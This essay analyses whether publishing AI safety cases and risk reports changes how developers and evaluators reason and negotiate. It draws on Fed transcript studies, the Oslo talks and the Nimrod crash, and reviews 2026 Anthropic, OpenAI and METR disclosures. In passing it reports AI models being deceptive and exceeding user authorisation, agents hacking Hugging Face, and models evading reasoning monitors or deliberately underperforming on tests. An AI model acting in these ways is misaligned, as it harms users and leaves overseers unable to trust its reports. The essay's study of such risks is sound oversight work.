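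Anthropic's behaviour since then does not support the strongest version of the fear. It has kept publishing detailed system cards and has added regular risk reports. In August 2026 it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters, which was a real failure rather than a contrived test. The company may have decided that its reputation for candour was worth some bad headlines, or that the news would come out anyway. Some disclosure is also compulsory now, so the public's reaction to the first report does not fully explain the later ones.

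Anthropic is also the company least likely to confirm the fear, because safety is a large part of its public identity. A more cautious developer could have responded to the same headlines by dropping a test from its next system card, and outsiders would have had no way to notice.

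## Does disclosure harden negotiating positions?

People change their behaviour when outsiders can watch them deliberate or bargain. After the US Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts of its meetings, its policymakers cited more data but questioned each other less. Negotiators in the European Union took more extreme opening positions when outsiders could see them. But these studies concern transparency of process, where outsiders can find out who said or demanded what. A safety case gives readers reasons and evidence without showing them the discussions behind it, and there is much less evidence on whether publishing one makes anyone bargain harder.

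### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that no record of what they said survived once the minutes were out. In October 1993, with the Fed under pressure from Congress, most members discovered that staff had kept a typed transcript of every meeting. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. From then on, members assumed that the public would eventually read everything they said.

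Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had told Congress that members would stop testing half-formed ideas if they expected publication, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could check his prediction because the committee had not chosen the change, few members expected it, and many of the same people spoke both before and after it.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modelled how the incentive to disagree differs in private and in public for a committee member who worries about their career. They tested the model on a record of what members said in meetings and found that members became less willing to disagree with the chairman after 1993.

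They needed a record of speech because the committee's votes are almost always unanimous or close to it. Meade (2005) counted the disagreements that members voiced in policy discussions between 1989 and 1997. Voting members disagreed in 11.8% of the 728 cases in which they stated a preference on interest rates, and non-voting members in 19.3% of 477 cases. A count of votes would miss much of this disagreement. The figures combine the years before and after the change, so they do not measure its effect.

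Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the transcripts from the same years. They followed the 19 people who were members when the news broke and examined the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members review the state of the economy, mostly from material they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates and have more room to improvise.

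The table shows how the average member's contribution changed after 1993. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Review of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30%* |
| Separate statements | −10% | −16%* |
| Questions | −3% | −29%* |
| Numbers cited | +53%* | +45%* |

Members spoke for longer and cited more data, but they conversed less, as if more of them were reading from a script. On this study's measure, the average member did not become significantly less likely to dissent.

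Other things changed around 1993, including the economy and the committee members' academic backgrounds. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience at the Fed. Newer members have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more.

The change altered how newer members spoke, relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience. In the economic review, they cited about four more numbers per meeting, a difference equal to half the previous average for all members, and raised a wider range of subjects. In the policy discussion, they made 1.6 fewer statements, asked half a question less, and kept closer to the subjects everyone else was discussing. A test that treated October 1990 as the date of the change showed almost none of these differences.

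The evidence that newer members dissented less is weaker. Hansen and colleagues trained a statistical model on Meade's data to recognise the subjects members discussed when they disagreed with the chairman. By that measure, newer members became about three percentage points more likely than the veterans to go along with him. When the researchers used the original record of disagreements instead, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

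Hansen and colleagues think the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. Their evidence is that newer members became more influential after 1993. When they raised a subject in the economic review, their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, were more likely to take it up in the policy discussion. This is good evidence that people listened to them, but it does not show that interest rate decisions improved. Measures of influence also cannot detect doubts that members kept to themselves.

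The real arguments might also have moved to private meetings, as they did at the Paris Peace Conference, but that probably does not explain the results. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But the results were stronger among the presidents of the regional banks, who worked outside Washington and had fewer chances for such conversations.

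If an AI company published the transcripts of its safety committee, its staff might similarly prepare better evidence and ask each other fewer questions. At the Fed, better preparation was clearest in the part of the meeting that members prepared in advance, which is the part most like a written safety case, and conformity appeared in the unscripted part. This suggests that a company might get better evidence without discouraging questions if it published its safety case and kept the committee's discussion private. That is only an inference, because the Fed published both parts and nobody has tested publishing only the prepared part.

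### Opening positions in the EU Council

A negotiation between a developer and a regulator, or between rival developers, is more like bargaining in the Council of the European Union than debate on the Fed's committee. Governments in the Council have different interests and bargain over laws that will bind them all, while the committee's members disagree about how to do a job they share.

Cross (2013), in *Striking a pose*, found that the Council's negotiators took more extreme opening positions when they knew outsiders could observe those positions, so the two ends of the negotiation began further apart. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing the posturing that the bargaining models predict.

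The Council's secretariat is more likely to withhold records of controversial negotiations. This would tend to hide the most divided talks, so it probably did not create the pattern Cross found.

A tough opening position does not always lead to a worse agreement. If both sides expect to make concessions, both may exaggerate at the start and still reach the same agreement, only later. The damage is greater if they cannot back down. *Back Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2016) describes the complaint of Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, that public diplomacy forces governments into declarations of principle from which they cannot easily retreat without endangering their survival in office. Cross's result supports the first part of this complaint, that publicity makes the declarations more extreme, but it does not show how often governments are then unable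 to retreat.

Whether disclosure hardens positions also depends on what the parties publish. Two developers negotiating a shared limit on training could release their test results but not their opening demands. Outsiders would learn from the results how dangerous the models are, whereas publishing a demand such as "we will accept no more than a month of extra tests" would mainly give a company's supporters a position to hold it to.

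### Watched delegates in Vietnam

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) describes a randomised experiment on the National Assembly of Vietnam, a one-party state. In 2010 the country's leading online newspaper created web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates. Each page carried transcripts of the delegate's remarks and a scorecard, updated daily, of their speeches, questions and criticisms of government policy. The other 318 delegates had no page. The Assembly already published its transcripts, but as Word files of 200 pages or more, so the new pages added an easy way to look up one delegate.

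On average, the pages made no difference to how many questions delegates asked or how critical the questions were. The researchers then compared provinces, because delegates from places with more internet subscribers had more readers. They estimated that a page changed the number of questions a delegate asked by:

0.271 − 0.179 × (internet subscriptions per 100 residents)

In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about 8 subscriptions per 100 residents, the estimated effect is a fall of more than one question per delegate (0.271 − 1.432 = −1.161), and the share of critical questions fell by about 12 percentage points. However, these delegates gave more speeches on draft laws, which seldom embarrass a minister.

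In a roughly average province, with 1.4 internet subscriptions per 100 residents, the formula gives an effect of almost zero. Below 1.5, the estimate is slightly positive. Anderson (2013) bases an objection on this in *Sunshine works*, a World Bank paper, arguing that the same results predict a positive but insignificant effect for more than 80% of delegates. Internet access was also associated with more critical speech in general. Malesky and colleagues call the internet results more speculative because only the pages were assigned at random, not internet access. The effect also shrinks when the baseline is the average of five earlier sessions instead of only the previous one.

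Delegates with a page were about 10% less likely to keep their seats at the next election, mainly because officials were less likely to nominate them again. The researchers found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages. Malesky and colleagues also cite a pilot study in Uganda, which holds competitive elections. Members of parliament there became 50% more likely to take part in later sessions after researchers published scorecards of their performance.

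The difference may depend on who can punish the speaker. Like officials in a one-party state, employees of an AI company depend on their superiors for promotion, not on the people who would read published minutes. An engineer who questioned a release in a public transcript could embarrass the company and gain nothing from the readers who agreed with her. A safety case can include her objection without naming her.

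### How published reasons could affect a negotiation

The Fed study is about deliberation under observation, the Council study is about bargaining positions taken under observation, and the Vietnam experiment is about what individual delegates said in the Assembly. None of them compares negotiators who published their reasons with negotiators who published only a result. An institution can publish its reasons without opening its deliberations. For years the European Central Bank released neither minutes nor transcripts of its policy meetings, but its president explained each decision at a press conference.

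Published reasons might still harden a position. Suppose a developer argues in a published safety case that a model is safe only because filters screen every conversation about pathogens. It can't then easily ask a regulator to let a large customer turn the filters off. The developer has lost some flexibility, but of a kind the regulator would want it to lose.

Giving reasons can also make it easier to concede. A regulator who demands another month without explanation looks weak if she settles for a week. If she explains that two tests are unfinished, she can give way once they are done, and everyone can see why. That would ease the pressure on loyal officials in Stasavage's model to hold firm, although biased officials can give reasons too.

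### The secret talks near Oslo

The 1993 agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization is a well-known success for secret negotiation. Official talks between Israel and a Palestinian delegation in Washington, with the press outside, had made little progress. In January 1993 two Israeli academics began meeting PLO officials in Norway. Israeli officials joined in May, and by August the two sides had agreed on a declaration of principles for Palestinian self-government. They signed it at the White House on 13 September.

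In 1993, the PLO recognised Israel's right to exist, and Israel recognised the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people. Either leadership would have suffered serious political damage at home if it had offered recognition publicly and been refused. Until January of that year, Israeli law had even banned most contact with the PLO. Secret talks let each side find out what the other would accept before it had to defend a position publicly.

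Wanis-St. John, who has studied back channels in Israeli–Palestinian negotiations, thinks secrecy protects fragile talks by keeping other people out, and also allows negotiators to agree to terms that may go against the interests of those they represent. Both were true of the Oslo talks. Most of the Palestinian negotiators in Washington did not know about them. Their leader, Haidar Abdel-Shafi, criticised the agreement because it postponed the question of Israeli settlements, which his delegation had treated as urgent. In Israel, opponents attacked the terms and criticised the government for presenting the public with a finished deal. The Israeli parliament endorsed the agreement by 61 votes to 50, and approved its successor in 1995 by only 61 to 59.

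So secrecy probably hurt the agreement's later acceptance, but it is hard to know how much. Polls in September 1993 found majority support on both sides. Support fell during years of attacks on civilians, settlement building and missed deadlines, any of which could have wrecked even an agreement negotiated in public. The talks in Norway also differed from those in Washington in more than secrecy. The PLO's leaders could make commitments that the delegation in Washington could not, which might be partly why the talks in Norway succeeded.

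The Oslo talks met Wilson's revised standard, since the parties published the main agreement, but they had not prepared anyone for it. Rival AI developers could negotiate a limit in private and still tell the public beforehand that they were negotiating, what risks they hoped to reduce and which outside experts they were consulting. This would not reveal their offers, but it would give up the secrecy that helped make Oslo possible, because neither side there could have admitted that it was talking to the other.

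### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic's experience suggests that public commitments don't necessarily trap the people who make them. In February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company withdrew its promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. Under the new policy, it would hold back on its own only if it were ahead of its competitors.

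Much of the damage from Anthropic's policy change was a loss of trust. thezvi writes that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and expects Anthropic to rewrite it whenever it sees fit. If Anthropic did not meet the standards it was recommending for the whole industry, at least while it was in the lead, Peter Wildeford would take that as a sign that its experiment in self-governance had largely failed. Holden Karnofsky defended the new version and argued that it would still push the company to reduce risks.

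Anthropic's reputation suffered among people who follow AI safety closely, but that is not evidence that the company lost customers, investors or staff, or that a government treated it more harshly. Other leading developers had weakened their pledges too, so disappointed critics had no obviously more faithful rival to support. The damage was too small to stop Anthropic from backing away from its own pledges.

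The promise may still have had an effect while it lasted, by making Anthropic spend more on safeguards so that it would never have to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Because the promise was public, outsiders could compare the old and new versions and see what had been removed, whereas a private understanding with a regulator could have disappeared without their noticing.

The retreat may do more harm in later negotiations. A public promise gives a negotiator leverage only if the other side believes that breaking it would hurt the negotiator. In the earlier example, a lone demand for 60 of the 100 units of computing power succeeded because the developer faced a penalty of half a unit for every unit it fell short. If the penalty were only a tenth of a unit, the same demand would get it about 53. Rivals who watched Anthropic withdraw its commitment have reason to assume the smaller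 penalty, for Anthropic and probably for everyone else. That makes public posturing less useful, but it also makes developers' promises less reassuring.

### What outside evaluators may publish

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were more generous in public than they reportedly were in private negotiations with outside evaluators. Reuters described those negotiations, relying partly on anonymous sources, and later reported the terms that Anthropic announced.

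| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI says they should have "editorial independence". |
| As late as 5 October | Both companies are seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, according to two people with knowledge of the talks. |
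| By 8 October | Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appear to have moved on, according to one person. |
| Early in the week of 12 October | Reuters publishes its report on the negotiations. |
| 14 October | METR proposes that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that the public learn about limits on access and redactions. |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. |

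Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether OpenAI had made major redactions.

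These replies and the Reuters report could both be true. A company can leave an evaluator free to reach its own conclusions and still want to approve the report, and Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some firms. The two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. That is a reason to control some details, but those details may also show how risky a model is.

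The order of events does not show why Anthropic's position changed. The reported shift came before Reuters published its story, so the story cannot have caused it, though the company may already have known that reporters were asking questions. The September promises may have made strict control embarrassing to defend. More than 200 researchers had also signed a public letter asking that evaluators control their own findings. Or the companies may simply have opened with a tough demand and then compromised, as negotiators often do.

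The usual account of posturing is that negotiators are tough in public and flexible in private. Here the companies took the softer position in public, because their audience in September wanted independent evaluators. Publicity discourages compromise if the audience wants toughness, but it can also lead negotiators to make a concession to an audience that wants openness and then try to take it back in private. Disclosing the companies' private demands would have made it harder for them to do this.

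The prospect of publication can also make evaluators more careful about offending developers, which is nearly the opposite of posturing. After AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings. OpenAI's feedback had led them to edit the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, they said, but nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, thinks evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

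### Two names for one dialogue

The United States and China avoided one public disagreement by describing the same talks differently. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between their presidents, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

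The American government could tell people at home that China had joined a conversation about the most powerful future systems, and China could join it without adopting an American term or the view of where AI is heading that the term implied. The talks could start without agreement on the name. Woods fears that transparency will destroy this kind of ambiguity, but it survived in two public statements that anyone could compare, since each government mainly needed its own audience to accept its version.

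The same ambiguity would cause trouble in an agreement limiting what either country could build. If one government thought the limit covered all advanced AI and the other thought it covered only superintelligence, each could accuse the other of cheating, or excuse its own violations, without having lied about what it signed.

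## Does writing for publication weaken the safety argument?

Publication can affect a safety case before any negotiation, because the people writing it know that outsiders will read it. At the Federal Reserve, members who expected publication prepared more carefully and questioned each other less. People writing a safety case might similarly produce a tidier argument but look less hard for reasons to doubt it. Greenblatt expects roughly this, so he wants AI companies to publish risk reports as their main disclosure instead.

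### Researchers as advocates

In his article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case gives researchers the job of arguing that a model is safe. He thinks this would distort their judgment, particularly since the company very likely wouldn't stop if they failed to show this. A weak argument would then mainly embarrass the company, so it would press its researchers to make the argument look as strong as possible.

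A risk report would instead present the strongest evidence on both sides. It would cover whether the company kept its commitments, what incidents it had, what its employees expect to happen, and which risks it lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not have to include an estimate of the risk. Greenblatt considers this more useful while experts disagree so much about AI, because a reader who rejects the company's reasoning can still use its evidence.

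Even when it is true, the statement "we found no evidence of danger" should reassure readers less if the company did not look hard. Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and tests never raise a false alarm. A team that searches hard finds the danger in 16 of the 20, so it gives 84 models a clean report, and 4 of those (about 5%) are dangerous. A team that wants to show its models are safe finds the danger in only 6, so it gives 94 models a clean report, and 14 of those (about 15%) are dangerous.

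Greenblatt is predicting how researchers will behave, and he concedes that a company could also press the people writing a risk report to play down their concerns. He claims only that asking them for both sides helps.

### Who has to prove what

The main objection to risk reports is that they are too lenient on developers. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so missing evidence counts against the developer. For example, if a trial of whether novices can make a pathogen with a model's help is unfinished on the release date, the safety case is incomplete. A risk report could list the unfinished trial among other uncertainties, and the company could release the model anyway.

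Greenblatt raises this objection himself, noting that evidence will probably be sparse and that companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. The same facts could support both "the company cannot show that its model is safe", which sounds like a reason to pause, and "there is no compelling evidence of danger", which sounds like permission to continue.

He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases, and he doubts that a bad safety case would alarm anyone enough to prompt strong action. Evidence of actual danger might do so, but he fears that employees would be less likely to look for it if their company concentrated on safety cases. He still thinks developers should announce when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe. They might even write a safety case and include it in the risk report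 for others to criticise.

It may be hard to tell when a developer reaches that point. As Greenblatt notes, a company may have secret models that are much more capable than its public ones, and outsiders know too little about training to be confident that a model isn't deliberately doing badly on tests. He is unsure whether any company could demonstrate safety to outsiders today without giving them much more information and access.

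His answer is strongest when no one has the power to refuse permission. Britain's nuclear regulators can reject a reactor design, so a company that gives them a poor safety case risks losing the project. If an AI regulator had the same power, a finding that a developer had not shown its system to be safe would have consequences even if it did not alarm the public.

OpenAI's leaders publicly accepted part of the burden of proof when they proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards at shared thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what the models do. But the proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments might play, so for now a developer could end up judging whether its own safeguards are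 adequate.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft was not written for the public, yet its authors assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and crashed near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the government asked to investigate, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct, and that the danger had existed for decades.

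The Nimrod's safety case missed the danger that destroyed XV230. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft had prepared the case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it handed over the work. The defence company QinetiQ, which was the independent adviser, failed to check the work properly.

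Secrecy did not prevent advocacy here, because the authors had other reasons to favour a reassuring answer. They already believed it, BAE wanted to complete a contract, and the ministry wanted a finished document. An AI company's staff could have similar reasons to approve a model in a confidential safety case, especially if they have already used the model for months without trouble.

One aircraft is too little evidence to show that publication adds no further pressure. Publication might not have saved XV230, since few members of the public could have assessed the duct. But readers could have asked, without understanding aircraft, why the authors considered the work complete with so many hazards still open.

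Haddon-Cave's remedy was close to Greenblatt's. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", partly to make the people writing them think about danger instead of assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues later suggested that people assessing AI systems should review a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

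### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. They think Greenblatt is right to criticise this, but they see it as a failure to write safety cases properly. In established practice, people writing a safety case collect evidence about risks throughout a system's development, so Greenblatt would be wrong to treat collecting evidence and arguing for safety as alternatives.

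The developer starts by listing hazards. For each one, it tries to remove the hazard, reduces the risk if it can't, and records what remains. For example, a model might learn about biological weapons from its training data. The developer cannot remove every relevant passage from so much data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds another safeguard. A designated "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Readers of the record could see what the developer tried and who accepted the risk.

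Under British safety regulation, risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an organisation may stop reducing a risk when further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Feakins and colleagues recognise that this is awkward to apply to AI, because engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and the severity of ending humanity seems infinite even if the probability is negligible. They suggest that the "reasonably practicable" rule eases the problem, but it is unclear how, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. Developers would still need another way to decide which tiny probabilities to accept.

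Starting the safety case early might reduce advocacy. A team that lists hazards before training begins does not yet have a model to defend. Once the company has spent heavily on the model and set a release date, the same people have much more to lose by finding a problem. The Nimrod's safety case was an extreme example of arguing for a decision already made, because it came some three decades after the aircraft entered service.

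Feakins and colleagues also point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their use in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. That record supports AI safety cases only if the researchers adopt those industries' methods. Readers may nevertheless trust an AI company's published "safety case" because of the name. The criticism has limits, because AI developers lack the detailed industry standards from which engineers in other fields derive many of their safety requirements, and some methods that work for predictable machines may not work for AI.

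### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's risk reports offer some evidence on whether Greenblatt's alternative works better. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material for its review of this part of the report. In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

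Anthropic had surveyed employees about their use of the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the possible answers were too coarse. For example, someone who thinks a model can do half of a researcher's job may have to answer "no" if the only question is whether it can do the whole job. METR also criticised the survey's framing and pointed to its own research on how badly calibrated such answers can be. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer.

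Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". For example, if 15 of 16 surveyed researchers say a model could not replace a junior colleague and one leaves the question blank, a company that reports 16 noes hides the possibility that the last person disagreed or was unsure. That person might also be the one who has tested the model most thoroughly.

In this example, the small sample is a bigger problem than the miscount. Suppose 17% of the company's researchers think the model could replace a junior colleague. A random sample of 16 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). So even if all 16 had really said no, a substantial minority of the company's researchers might disagree.

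METR also found that Anthropic's overall argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it, which could also contribute to the danger. This omission was serious because, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by November METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed partly because its own tests after the release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model. Waiting to see what happens also becomes a worse way to check a safety argument as models become more dangerous,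 because the first sign of an error could be a catastrophe.

So asking for a risk report did not guarantee a balanced assessment. The miscount may have been innocent, but it made the result look more reassuring. Authors who expect a reassuring result are less likely to notice that kind of mistake.

Outside review did lead to changes. Anthropic planned to revise the public report, and METR published one review of the original and another of the expected changes. METR recommended that readers use the first. This precaution is useful because a company could otherwise correct its argument after a review and leave readers thinking it had been sound from the start.

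### Anthropic's August report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters. Someone writing only to make the company look good would have had little reason to include either.

The change in the misalignment rating shows one advantage of a risk report over a safety case with a fixed limit. The safety case might have reached the same conclusion in February and August, if both "low" and "very low" were under the limit, but readers of the risk reports could see that Anthropic thought the danger had grown. They would learn more from numbers or clear definitions, because "low" could mean very different probabilities to different people.

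The gap in the filters shows a limit of any written argument. Careful readers could have followed every step of Anthropic's February argument about biological risk without discovering the gap, because finding it required checking where the filters were running. METR's May review, which dealt with automated research, would not have been expected to find it either.

METR reviewed the August report in October. According to thezvi, it questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, much as it had in May. The criticism matters even though METR accepted the company's conclusion both times, because Anthropic may use the same methods to assess its next model. If those methods would have produced a reassuring answer even for an unsafe model, the company could keep getting reassuring answers after the risk stopped being low.

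### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has adopted the kind of document that Greenblatt distrusts. In September 2026 it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It said this would ideally be a full safety case, but acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

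Some of its guidelines, including the written dissent and the senior leaders' vetoes, could counteract advocacy. The managers responsible for a training run would also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews, as 卜 reported. This might give managers a reason to find problems early, to avoid blame for an incident, but also a reason to make the safety case look convincing, to get credit for it.

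OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. According to The Indian Express, this is to stop models from evading the monitors that read their reasoning. If training rewarded reasoning that looked good, the reasoning would become worse evidence of what the model was doing. Greenblatt has a similar worry about researchers who write to make their company look good.

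thezvi thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully implemented the guidelines, but he doubts that they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that they rely on listing the remaining risks, which presumably fails when a risk occurs to nobody. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model abandoned it. Otherwise, a company could report few incidents while its models were regularly trying to cause them.

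In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The cancellation is evidence against Greenblatt's assumption that a company would carry on regardless, though Altman described it as normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users. It also fits Greenblatt's view that evidence of danger is more persuasive than a weak argument for safety, because OpenAI acted on specific problems found in tests and nobody needed to show that a safety case had failed.

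Besides introducing safety cases, OpenAI said in November that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mostly on monitoring and keeping the model away from the live internet. It relies more on the model's good behaviour once the model has wider access. This staged approach is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want than a single argument at release would be.

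OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these safety cases in full by early December 2026. It agreed to give safety case documentation to Transluce, one of its outside evaluators, for a six-week assessment. It also announced four claims, quoted by thezvi, that Apollo would test. The claims are that training did not encourage OpenAI's models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

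These claims resemble the outline of a safety case, and outsiders can already criticise them. For example, the claim that models have never attempted subversion depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a company that cannot detect attempts will not find any. Readers can see this without the confidential evidence, but they would need that evidence to judge whether OpenAI's detection works.

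The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August risk report may be the closest thing to a complete published safety case for a leading company's models. It also comes close to Greenblatt's idea of a safety case inside a risk report.

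## Can outsiders judge a safety argument when evidence is withheld?

Readers who cannot see the evidence for a safety argument have to rely on someone who has. For the leading AI companies, that has mostly been METR, which reviewed confidential material from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between August 2025 and November 2026. During that time METR gained access to much more material and clearer rights to tell the public what was missing. But while it could say in August 2025 that nothing missing from its report had affected its conclusions, by November 2026 its conclusions rested largely on evidence that the public could not read.

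### Reviews before November 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested the model, read its reasoning and received OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" (METR, 2025). The checklist covered facts that testing could not establish, such as whether training might have made the model's written reasoning misleading. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, and METR disclosed this to its readers.

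Lucas Sato of METR later said that the public version left out the exact wording and some details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of this had affected the conclusions. But the wording of an assurance can matter. "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" would be a stronger assurance than "we are not aware of having done so", and readers had to trust METR to notice the difference.

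In October 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic decided what to cut, and METR could tell readers whether the cuts seemed appropriate. METR learned in confidence, for example, how much Anthropic had scaled up its training from one model to the next. This number mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on its new models being similar to older ones, and the public could not check it. METR also questioned employees in writing and in interviews. One exchange helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make a model's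 reasoning harder to monitor. But METR warned that it had taken many answers on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

METR also read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, contains a synopsis of the redactions. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. When METR (2026) independently reviewed Anthropic's next risk report in May, it again saw confidential material, but this time it did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

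METR's report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also published in May 2026, gave the companies more control. All four let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that, except where noted in the text, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions.

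A company could also withdraw without METR announcing it. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but the published results might come only from those with the least to hide. If a fifth company had dropped out after reading a damning private report, the published results would have listed the same four companies.

METR and Redwood Research later admitted that some of their own redactions in the investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August 2026 reflected a fear of losing future access. A rule that stops a company from censoring a report would not prevent this, because the reviewers make these redactions themselves.

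### METR's report on Anthropic's research

If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

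METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

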